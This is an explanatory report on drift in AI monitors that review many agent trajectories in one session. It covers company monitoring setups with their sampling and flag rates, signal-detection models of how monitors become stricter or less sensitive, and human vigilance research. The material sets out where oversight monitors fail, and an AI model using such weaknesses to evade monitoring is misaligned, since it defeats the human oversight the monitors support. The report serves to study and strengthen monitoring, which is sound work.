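# Drift in AI monitors that review many agent trajectories in one session

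## What could drift when an AI monitor reviews many trajectories in one session?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands, editing files and calling other software. AI companies now give agents a good deal of their internal work, including safety research and model training, and nobody has time to read everything the agents do. So the companies have another language model, the monitor, read the records and flag whatever looks like misconduct. People then look at the flagged cases and decide how to respond. This is usually called offline monitoring, the term GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* also uses, because the review comes after the agent has acted.

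If a monitor reads a hundred records in one session, and the earlier records and its verdicts on them stay in its context, they may influence its next verdict, which should depend only on the record under review. After a hundred clean records, the monitor may pass the next one too easily, or it may flag it on weak evidence, as though a bad one were due. No published experiment appears to test exactly this, with a monitor looking for rare misconduct over a long series, so the evidence has to come from related cases: human inspectors, language models that grade other material, and monitors with very long inputs.

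### What the monitor reads, and what stays in view

A trajectory is the full record of one agent's run on one task: the instructions, the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and the messages it wrote. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript" and "trajectory" as synonyms and includes the agent's reasoning in the record. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes each record as equivalent to dozens of pages.

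*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) formally defines the monitor as a pair (M, P) of a model and a prompt. The monitor takes one trajectory as input, without the agent's private reasoning, and outputs its own reasoning and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

The model's weights stay fixed while the monitor works, and nothing carries over from one call to the next except the text that someone puts back into its context window (the text it can take into account at once). If the monitor judges the same trajectory differently at position 5 and at position 150, then, random variation aside, the text accumulated in between must be the cause. Drift in this sense is narrower than in everyday use because it doesn't include fatigue or learning.

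How much accumulates in the monitor's context depends on how the operator arranges the reviews. The simplest way is to start a new context for every trajectory, containing only the instructions and that trajectory's record. Because the monitor sees no earlier records or verdicts, the order of the reviews makes no difference, and they could all run at once.

An operator can also put many trajectories into one prompt and ask for a list of verdicts. The monitor then sees the whole batch before it writes anything, so it can compare the tenth trajectory with the ninetieth. But it writes the verdicts in order, so the first nine are already in its context when it writes the tenth.

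In a turn-by-turn session, the monitor receives one trajectory at a time. It reads the first and gives a verdict, then reads the second with the first and its verdict still visible, and so on. It gives each verdict before seeing any later trajectories. Below, "session" always means this arrangement.

A session fills the monitor's context window fairly soon. In one of the three sets of trajectories in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring*, the median record was about 21,800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a window of a million tokens would hold about 45 of them. A longer session needs shorter records, a larger window, or software that reduces each old trajectory to a note and a verdict. With such software, past verdicts would make up much more of what remains in the monitor's context.

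### What companies do now

As far as GovAI is aware, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring, and their publications suggest that their monitors review each trajectory separately.

The fullest account is in the risk update that Anthropic published in April 2026 for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, cover most internal users. One reads only what the agent wrote; the other reads the prompts as well. The prompt-reading monitor covers:

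- 25% of the calls in which an agent on one of the common scaffolds (the software that turns a model into an agent) takes an action;
- 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use;
- 0.02% of everything;
- whatever the other monitor has flagged.

A run usually contains many actions, so sampling individual calls still gives the monitor most prompts from the common scaffolds. The monitors flagged between 0.3% and 1.2% of internal traffic, depending on the version. A later stage discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts, software summarises the rest in layers, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week.

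Anthropic runs the monitor many times within a single transcript, so the repeated calls cover one trajectory rather than many, and the update does not describe passing one call's verdict to the next. A prompt that researchers modelled on Anthropic's also covers one transcript at a time. It contains instructions and a single transcript, and the monitor must answer "true" or "false" on the first line of its reply.

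By August 2026 the prompt-reading monitor had moved to Opus 4.8 at the same sampling rates, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published late that month, adds that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking was reading 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, including the agent's full conversation, and that several different monitors checked each trajectory.

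The number of transcripts is another reason to review each one separately. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan selected. For smaller sets, the open-source tool in AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel, so the monitor has no earlier verdicts to refer to during each review.

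Neither company documents having a monitor review many trajectories in one session, but such sessions may still happen. Anthropic withholds parts of its description from the public version, and the layered summaries in its second stage may well bring several cases into one context. A researcher who pastes thirty logs into a chat window and asks about each in turn has also set up such a session.

### Why anyone would want a session

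One attraction of reviewing many trajectories in one session is that the monitor needs its instructions only once, and these can include a long policy, a list of categories of harm and notes on what counts as normal in a particular codebase. But if the model has to process the whole context again at every turn, a session of 200 equally long trajectories means processing 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 trajectories' worth of text, compared with 200 for separate reviews. Operators can avoid the repeated work by caching, which means storing the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. However, they can also cache the instructions for separate reviews, which removes most of the advantage of using one session.

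The better reason for reviewing runs together is that some misconduct is spread across several of them. Standard monitors score one context at a time, so they miss harm that shows only when several are read together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an ordinary monitor scores each context, software groups similar ones, and in rare cases a language model reads the most suspicious members of a group together. In simulated traffic, this caught spread-out misuse about 30% earlier than standard monitoring did. According to rud.is, Anthropic makes a related case for keeping customer data for 30 days. The company says it caught several attacks through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests over time.

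This is a good argument for reading some trajectories together, but a much weaker one for reading all incoming trajectories one after another in a single context. The joint reader that Brown and colleagues built gets a small selection of related contexts, chosen because they already look suspicious. In a session over an ordinary day's traffic, the trajectories are mostly unrelated and nearly all of them are clean, so the monitor finds few connections and produces a long run of identical verdicts.

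### How to measure a change in the monitor

It is hard to tell whether a monitor has drifted without separating three quantities. Prevalence is the share of trajectories that are actually bad. The hit rate is the share of bad trajectories that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean ones it flags.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors, measuring the false-alarm rate and the miss rate (one minus the hit rate). For most of the models, fewer misses went with more false alarms. The benchmark's 3,010 cases pair each bad trajectory with a clean one, and the monitor sees one request and one trajectory at a time. The results therefore describe separate reviews at a prevalence of 50%, rather than a session in which bad cases are rare.

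Signal detection theory describes such a trade-off using two quantities, sensitivity and criterion. Suppose a single number represents the evidence of misconduct that the monitor gets from each trajectory. The numbers for clean trajectories follow a bell curve around a low average, and those for bad trajectories follow a bell curve with the same spread around a higher average. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It measures how well the monitor separates bad trajectories from clean ones, wherever it sets its threshold for flagging. The criterion, c, is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means that the monitor leans towards "clean" and needs more evidence before it flags a trajectory.

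Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.05) ≈ −1.64. The hit rate is Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ converts a point on the curve back into a proportion. These formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, and a real monitor's evidence may well be less regular. It is still useful to measure how well the monitor separates bad trajectories from good ones (d′) independently of how readily it flags them (c).

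A monitor's criterion can drift even if the operator's cut-off stays fixed. Suppose a monitor gives scores from 1 to 10 and the operator has chosen a cut-off of 7. If the monitor comes to score every trajectory one point lower than it would have at the start, the criterion has risen, because only trajectories that would have scored at least 8 at the start now reach the cut-off.

Suppose a session has 200 trajectories, 2 of which are bad (1% prevalence), and the monitor has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% (d′ ≈ 2.49, c ≈ 0.40). On average, it will flag 1.6 of the 2 bad trajectories and 9.9 of the 198 clean ones, so about one in seven of its 11.5 flags will be correct. A 5% false-alarm rate is high compared with Anthropic's pipeline, where the monitors flag about 1% of traffic or less, but Brown and colleagues report that their standard monitor caught essentially all attacks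 confined to one context at that rate.

The table shows what the same monitor would do if its criterion moved by 0.5 in either direction, if its sensitivity fell to 1.5, or if it became both stricter and less sensitive. To keep the arithmetic simple, each row assumes the change holds for the whole session, though real drift would presumably build up gradually.

| State of the monitor | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected flags | Correct flags |
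|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.49 | 0.40 | 80% | 5% | 11.5 | 1.6 |
| Stricter criterion | 2.49 | 0.90 | 63% | 1.6% | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Looser criterion | 2.49 | −0.10 | 91% | 12.6% | 26.8 | 1.8 |
| Lower sensitivity | 1.50 | 0.40 | 64% | 12.5% | 26.0 | 1.3 |
| Stricter and less sensitive | 1.50 | 0.90 | 44% | 4.9% | 10.6 | 0.9 |

Identifying what has drifted requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If the hit rate drops from 80% to about 63%, the monitor may have adopted a stricter criterion for flagging, or it may have become worse at telling bad trajectories from good ones. The false-alarm rate distinguishes these cases, because it falls to 1.6% in the first and rises to 12.5% in the second. The false-alarm rate is also ambiguous by itself, since a looser criterion and a loss of sensitivity both raise it to about 12.5%, and only the hit rate separates them. The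 hit rate is harder to observe. With 2 bad trajectories in a session, a monitor that hasn't drifted misses at least one of them 36% of the time, so a miss late in a single session is little evidence of drift. Companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain misconduct, but a hit rate from separate reviews does not show how the monitor performs at position 150 in a session.

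### Three forms of drift

The first candidate is assimilation, a shift of the next verdict towards the verdicts already given. After a run of clean verdicts, for example, the monitor would assume that the next trajectory is probably clean too. At 1% prevalence, the monitor in the example calls about 188 of the 200 trajectories clean, so assimilation would mostly lead to a stricter criterion for flagging. After a cluster of flags, it would instead loosen the criterion.

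Compensation is a shift away from the verdicts already given. After a long run of clean trajectories, the monitor loosens its criterion for flagging, as if a bad one were due. The cause may be a quota expectation, the belief that a stretch of a given length must contain a certain number of bad cases. In the example, the monitor would catch slightly more of the bad trajectories but give its human reviewers more than twice as many flags to read.

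Loss of sensitivity means the monitor gets worse at telling bad trajectories from clean ones. Unlike the other two kinds of drift, it need not depend on what the earlier verdicts were, and may result from the length of the context alone.

These changes can happen together, and the combination in the last row of the table is the one to worry about. When a monitor becomes both stricter and less sensitive, its expected flags fall from 11.5 to 10.6, a difference too small to notice from one session to the next, while its hit rate falls from 80% to 44%. Assimilation in some sessions could also offset compensation in others, so that the average criterion looks steady.

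## When is it rational to expect the next trajectory to be bad, or clean?

A monitor can be right to shift its criterion during a session, because earlier trajectories sometimes help predict whether the next one will be bad. Whether they do depends on how the stream comes to contain bad trajectories. For simplicity, the four cases below assume that the monitor learns whether each trajectory was bad after giving its verdict. Monitors in real sessions don't get this feedback, and the difference matters a great deal.

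### Known prevalence, unrelated trajectories

Suppose that 1% of trajectories are bad, that the monitor's instructions give this figure, and that each trajectory is bad or clean independently of the others. Then the next trajectory has a 1% chance of being bad, whatever came before. A run of 200 clean trajectories is not unusual (its probability is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%), and the 201st still has a 1% chance of being bad.

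If each trajectory independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad trajectory among the first 201 is 87% before the session starts. After 200 clean trajectories, the chance that the next one is bad is still 1%. These two probabilities are easy to confuse. Thinking that a bad trajectory is overdue is the gambler's fallacy, which people also commit in real decisions. In this case, any influence of the earlier trajectories is an error, whether it makes the monitor stricter or looser.

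### Unknown prevalence

Operators rarely know the prevalence of bad trajectories. When it is unknown, a long clean run is evidence that it is low, so the monitor should expect fewer bad trajectories than it did at the start.

The usual way to calculate how many fewer is the Beta-Bernoulli model, which Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, set out for coin flips. Let θ be the unknown prevalence. Before the session, each possible value of θ gets a weight proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). This is the Beta(a, b) distribution, and its mean is a/(a+b). If n trajectories then turn out to include k bad ones, the probability of that record is proportional to θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives a new Beta distribution with a+k in place of a and b+n−k in place of b. The chance that the next trajectory is bad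 is the mean of this new distribution:

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as having already reviewed a+b trajectories, a of them bad. With Beta(1, 99), the expected prevalence is 1/100. After 200 clean trajectories it falls to 1/300, or about 0.33%, so it is rational to lower the estimate somewhat after a clean run. The estimate depends only on the counts, so a bad trajectory has the same effect on the final estimate at position 1 as at position 200.

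How much the monitor should update depends on how much evidence supported the 1%. Beta(10, 990) also has a mean of 1%, but it represents ten times as much earlier evidence, so after the same 200 clean trajectories the estimate falls only to 10/1200, or 0.83%. The calculation also assumes that the prevalence stays the same. If the company switches its agents to a new model after trajectory 150, the old model's clean record is much weaker evidence about later trajectories.

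### A fixed number of bad trajectories

Suppose that a batch of 50 contains exactly one bad trajectory, in a random position, and that the monitor's instructions include this information. The chance that the first trajectory is bad is 1/50, or 2%. After 25 clean ones, the bad one must be among the remaining 25, so the chance that the next is bad is 4%. After 49 clean ones, it is 100%. In general, with K bad trajectories in a batch of N, the chance after m trajectories, j of them bad, is (K−j)/(N−m).

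If an operator plants exactly one bad trajectory as a test in every batch of 50, a monitor is right to expect it more strongly as clean ones accumulate, and to expect the rest of the batch to be clean once it has appeared. Ordinary traffic has no such quota. An average of one in 50 allows for batches with none and batches with three, so a monitor told that "about 2% are bad" has no reason to expect exactly one in each 50.

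### Bad trajectories that come in clusters

Misconduct may also have a common cause, such as one agent with a bad disposition or a task that invites cheating. Suppose that 2% of agents misbehave in half of their trajectories and the others never do. The prevalence is still 1%. But if the session presents several trajectories from one agent in a row, one bad trajectory shows that this agent misbehaves, and the chance that its next trajectory is bad rises from 1% to 50%. If the first trajectory is clean, the chance falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

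A flag should make the monitor more suspicious of related trajectories, which is part of the case for the grouped reading that Brown and colleagues built. It is an error for the monitor to become more suspicious of trajectories that have no connection to the flagged one.

### How far the threshold should move

A change in the chance that the next trajectory is bad also changes how much evidence the monitor should demand before flagging it. Bayes' rule in odds form says that the odds after reading a trajectory equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the trajectory were bad than if it were clean. If a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, the monitor should flag whenever these odds exceed 1 to R. With two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is

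c = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln R] / d′

where p is the chance, before reading, that the trajectory is bad. The monitor in the running example has d′ ≈ 2.49 and c ≈ 0.40. At 1% prevalence, that criterion is the best one if a miss costs about 36 times as much as a false alarm. Keeping the same costs gives these values for the four cases:

| Situation | Chance that the next is bad | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
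|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known prevalence of 1%, any history | 1% | 0.40 | 80% | 5% |
| Beta(1, 99), after 200 clean | 0.33% | 0.85 | 65% | 1.8% |
| One bad in 50, at the start | 2% | 0.12 | 87% | 8.7% |
| One bad in 50, after 25 clean | 4% | −0.17 | 92% | 14% |
| Same agent, after one bad trajectory | 50% | −1.45 | 99.6% | 58% |

In the second row, the hit rate drops from 80% to 65%, almost as far as it does when the criterion drifts by 0.5, but here the drop is the right response. An experimenter can't call such a drop an error without knowing what the monitor had reason to assume about prevalence. If the monitor knows that exactly one of 50 trajectories is bad and that the first 49 were clean, it should flag the last one whatever is in it, and the verdict then contains no information about what the agent did.

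### What changes when the monitor sees only its own verdicts

In a real session, the monitor isn't told which trajectories were bad. It has the earlier trajectories and its own verdicts on them, and the verdicts are a poor substitute for the true labels. At 1% prevalence, the monitor in the example flags 11.5 of 200 trajectories on average, or 5.75%. If it treats its flag rate as the prevalence, its estimate is almost six times the true rate. It would flag 5% even if every trajectory were clean. A more cautious monitor that starts from a Beta(1, 99) prior and counts each flag as a bad case would still reach an estimate of (1 + 11.5)/300, or 4.2%, after 200 trajectories, when it should have stayed near 1%.

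A monitor that knew its own error rates could correct for this, since prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate). In the example, this gives 0.75/75 = 1%. But over 200 trajectories, chance variation in the number of flags typically moves the corrected estimate by about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the prevalence, so the monitor can learn very little about a 1% prevalence from 200 verdicts of this quality.

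In the other cases too, the monitor's verdicts are much weaker evidence than knowing which earlier trajectories were bad. If exactly one trajectory in a batch of 50 is bad and the monitor has judged the first 49 clean, the chance that the last one is bad is about 9%. It would be 100% if those 49 were known to be clean, but the monitor far more likely missed the bad one earlier. With the misbehaving agents, a flag raises the chance that the same agent's next trajectory is bad to about 7%, rather than the 50% that would follow from a trajectory known to be bad, because most flags are false alarms.

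A monitor that learns from its own verdicts also changes the verdicts it will learn from next. As an extreme case, suppose the true prevalence of bad trajectories stays at 1%, but after each long stretch the monitor takes the share it just flagged as the new prevalence and sets the best criterion for that estimate. It flags 5.75% of the first stretch. Using 5.75% as the prevalence, it loosens its criterion and flags 19% of the next stretch, then 35%, then 49%, and levels off at about 73%.

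The feedback can also make a monitor flag less and less. A monitor with the same sensitivity that gives equal weight to misses and false alarms starts with a strict criterion, c ≈ 1.85. It catches 27% of the bad trajectories, raises almost no false alarms, and flags 0.37% of all trajectories. If it uses that flag rate as its estimate of prevalence, it becomes stricter and catches 16% of the bad trajectories, then 10% after the next update, and each drop in the flag rate seems to confirm the lower estimate. The direction of the feedback depends on which error is more common, because the flag rate overstates the prevalence when false alarms outnumber misses and understates it in the reverse case.

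Real monitors' expectations would presumably shift less than this, because they would keep some of their initial assumption. Feeding human review results back into the session would also help, but reviewers look mostly at flagged cases, so they would correct the false alarms while misses would still count as clean.

### How language models update on sequences

Language models have long answered direct questions about independent events correctly. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, described 150 tosses of a fair coin, the last of which came up heads, and asked for the chance of tails on the next. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all old models by now, answered correctly in every one of 100 replies. But this is a textbook question with no streak in it, and a model that answers it correctly may still not apply the rule of independence when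 it judges an ambiguous record after 150 clean ones.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that a monitor would treat unrelated trajectories as independent. In the paper's slot-machine games, some replies after a losing streak treated recent outcomes as hot or cold, and some models looked for patterns more often than others. But these models were placing bets, not reviewing trajectories, and seeing a machine as "cold" could lead a model to expect another loss (assimilation) as easily as a win (compensation).

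A model estimating a rate from a sequence comes close to the Beta-Bernoulli answer on average but departs from it in the details. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, because the models violated a consistency condition that a Bayesian learner's successive predictions must meet. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that result but argue that the violations can have little effect on prediction accuracy. After 256 coin flips, two Qwen2.5 models predicted the next one almost as well as the exact calculation, with an added loss of only 0.011 to 0.020 bits per flip. Reordering the same flips can still change a model's prediction, which would not happen with the exact calculation.

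Instructions may not remove this sensitivity to order. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a defendant's guilt over three rounds, and their conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. The models still deviated from Bayes' rule when the prompt asked them to follow it. However, all of that evidence was about one case, whereas the earlier trajectories a monitor has seen are separate cases from the one it is judging.

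Order effects likely arise in part because models give recent outcomes more weight. Gupta and colleagues showed small open models 100 coin flips and found that a Bayesian calculation fitted the models' predictions best if it discounted older flips. The best-fitting discount factors ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 per flip, or an effective memory of 1.4 to 11 flips. A monitor with a memory of 11 trajectories couldn't learn a prevalence of 1%. It would put the chance of a bad trajectory at about 9% right after a confirmed one, and well below 1% forty clean trajectories later. But the coin in this test switched halfway from 75% heads to 25%, so some discounting was appropriate.

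*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) studied reactions to rare events in a game where one option occasionally brought a large gain or loss. The models reacted most strongly on the very next trial, avoiding the option after a large loss and choosing it after a large gain, whereas people's reactions rose and fell over later trials. If monitors behave the same way as the models, a flag would make them more suspicious of the next trajectory, even if the two trajectories were unrelated.

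*BayesBench* has the setup most like a session. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models one coin flip per message, up to 100, and compared their predictions with the exact answer. The smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. Each question included the running totals of heads and tails, so these errors did not come from miscounting. On a stream that is nearly all clean, a monitor that overshot in this way would show more assimilation than the evidence supports. The format also mattered, mostly for small models. Qwen 3B, the most affected, had an average error of 26 percentage points with one flip per message and 15 with ten. Samanta and colleagues did not see this effect when each message contained a self-contained item, as a trajectory would be.

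These results come from coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and the models were told each outcome. A monitor must work out each outcome from dozens of pages, when only about 1% of trajectories are bad, and its context holds its own verdicts rather than the true outcomes. The changes may not be gradual, either. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), an early study of GPT-3.5 models, found that the output switched abruptly from random-looking flips to repeating a pattern once the context contained enough of it.

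Newer models do better, at least if they write out the counts. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence about a coin, then added sixteen new flips. From the change in the estimate, they calculated the weight each model gave the old evidence, measured in flips. A perfect Bayesian would give 64 old flips a weight of 64. Nine open models gave them a weight of 20 to 53 when they were presented as a list of outcomes, and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary of the counts. When three of these models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the counts and added the new flips, and the weight was 58 to 67 in either format. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were also near 64 in both formats, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

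Li and colleagues also tested whether models keep to a stated rate after seeing new evidence, as a monitor needs to when the prevalence of bad trajectories is known. When asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, all six of the models tested in most detail kept to the rate that the prompt told them to assume. When asked about the next toss, four of the six departed from it. Judging whether the current trajectory is bad is more like the question about the next toss, so writing "1% are bad" into a monitor's instructions may not be enough to make it disregard the earlier trajectories.

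Better arithmetic also doesn't protect a monitor from being misled by its own earlier judgments. The reasoning models in this experiment followed the counts they had written down, including the wrong ones. A monitor that notes "11 bad out of 200 so far" may update on that tally almost perfectly, but the 11 are trajectories it flagged, and probably only one or two of them are actually bad.

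## What happens to people who inspect long runs of mostly clean cases?

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips from German submarines the longer they had been on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Later research on human inspectors has found evidence of both assimilation and compensation. People who look for rare targets tend to demand more evidence before they report one, but people who give many verdicts in a row also tend to lean away from the verdict they have just been giving. Which tendency is stronger seems to depend a good deal on whether people get feedback on their errors, and a monitor gets none during a session.

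### The vigilance decrement

In Mackworth's clock test, people watched a pointer that moved one step every second and reported when it jumped two steps. There were 12 double steps in 20 minutes, the same 1% prevalence as in the running example. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to the US National Research Council's *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In later studies, the decrement was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

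*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Norman Mackworth counted only hits. When psychologists began to apply signal detection theory in the early 1960s, they disagreed about why hits declined during a watch. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded in 1963 that the criterion rose while sensitivity stayed the same. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

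Whether people lose sensitivity over time or only adopt a stricter criterion may depend on the task. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman had people monitor sounds played at a rate of either 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to compare each sound with a standard held in memory. Hit and false-alarm rates fell in every condition, as they would with a stricter criterion, but sensitivity fell only when the memory task was combined with the faster rate. See and colleagues later reviewed 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks, with an average effect size of 0.71.

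Some of those losses are probably artefacts. In most vigilance tasks, people raise so few false alarms that the rate can hardly fall. If their criterion rises, only the hit rate has room to drop, so the calculated d′ falls even though sensitivity hasn't changed. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 with people who watched a stream of words for four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional near misses, such as animals without four legs, which drew enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers calculated sensitivity from only the targets and near misses, they found that people had become stricter but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but don't think it justifies rejecting losses of sensitivity in every vigilance task.

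People could make the same mistake when interpreting a monitor's results. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a session with 200 clean trajectories produces one false alarm on average, so nobody could tell from one session whether the rate had halved.

### Rare targets

The vigilance decrement is a change over the course of a watch. A second line of research compares people who see many targets with people who see few. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate rose from 7% when half the images had a target to 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

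Many real inspectors work at or below the bottom of that range. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to Wolfe (2016) in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Training doesn't remove the effect, which researchers have also found in radiologists and airport screeners. Zsido, Hout and colleagues (2024) found in two experiments that people missed rare threatening targets just as they missed rare harmless ones, as reported in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*. Stressing what is at stake may help more, since Kunar and colleagues' volunteers missed fewer cancers in mammograms after reading about the medical importance of the task.

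Detection also depends on how often each kind of target appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) used data from a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items, and found that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had little practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

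Practice is less of a problem in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), in which people looked for the letters T and L among similar shapes. One letter appeared in 40% of displays and the other in 10%, with the roles assigned at random, and the other half of the displays contained neither. Participants found 41% of the common letters and 37% of the rare ones. The gap is small, but it suggests that a monitor could regularly flag one kind of misconduct and still become worse at finding another kind that hasn't come up in the session.

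### Why people miss them

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. The explanation matters for AI monitors because some of the proposed causes have no counterpart in a language model.

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that when targets are rare, people stop searching an image sooner and also want more evidence before they call an item a target. Eye-tracking supports the first claim. In a study by Peltier and Becker where 10% of displays contained a target, people had never looked at 76% of the targets they missed.

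Becker and colleagues then tested whether early quitting fully explains why people miss more targets when targets are rare, using displays that people could not quit. One group watched letters drift continuously across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key when they saw a target. Another group searched still displays of the same letters, and each display stayed up for six seconds whatever they pressed. Across the two groups, people found 48% of targets at 40% prevalence and 44% at 10% prevalence. The researchers detected no difference in the size of this effect between moving and still displays.

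They suggest that a threshold rises earlier in the process. In their account, people first take in the whole scene roughly, then look more closely only at items that stand out enough or look enough like the target. When targets are rare, an item must stand out more to get that closer look. However, the false-alarm rate didn't differ detectably between the two prevalences, so we can't tell from these results whether people became stricter or searched less well.

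A simpler explanation is habit. Someone who has pressed the "nothing there" key 50 times may press it again before noticing a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their previous answer, and most of the misses of rare targets disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) reported that people still often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves, so habit can't be the whole explanation either.

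The newest candidate explanation is mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and tracked how often their minds wandered. They attributed most of the misses to it. If they are right, much of what looks like a stricter criterion may be mind wandering instead. A person who isn't paying attention reports nothing, so both hits and false alarms fall. Klein and Feltmate point out that this is difficult to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

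### The part that feedback plays

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the best summary of how low prevalence affects people. This meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%). People's criterion for reporting a target was stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity hardly differed (0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero).

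These standard deviations measure how much people vary, so 1.80 can't be used as a shift in c in the formulas for the running example. It is probably also somewhat too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished, and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. They still argue that the direction of the shift is reliable, because they expect nearly any new study of this kind to find a stricter criterion.

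The criterion shifted by about 0.05 standard deviations more for every percentage point of difference between the two prevalences. The shift was also 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that told people after every answer whether they had been right. That second estimate is imprecise (the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86), and it comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways. The kind of image, the observers' expertise and time limits made no reliable difference.

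Experiments that vary the feedback within one task have had similar results. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe had novices and experts look for cancerous blood cells. When cancerous cells were rare, both groups became less willing to call a cell cancerous if they received feedback, but their willingness didn't change significantly without it. Song and Wolfe found the same pattern when people looked for road hazards, and Papesh and colleagues found it when people matched unfamiliar faces.

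Caruso and colleagues explain this by how common people expect targets to be. When targets are rare, people who get feedback are mostly told that they were right to answer "nothing there", so they learn how rare targets are. People without feedback have only their own answers to go by. After a long run of answering "nothing there", they may conclude that targets are rare or start to wonder whether they are missing some.

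False feedback can shift people's criterion. In an experiment by Kunar and colleagues, 60 volunteers without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, one group was falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than volunteers who got no feedback, with no significant change in sensitivity. A third group, told they were doing slightly better than most people, performed like the group without feedback. In a second experiment, the researchers gave false feedback about both kinds of error, and false alarms rose but misses did not fall.

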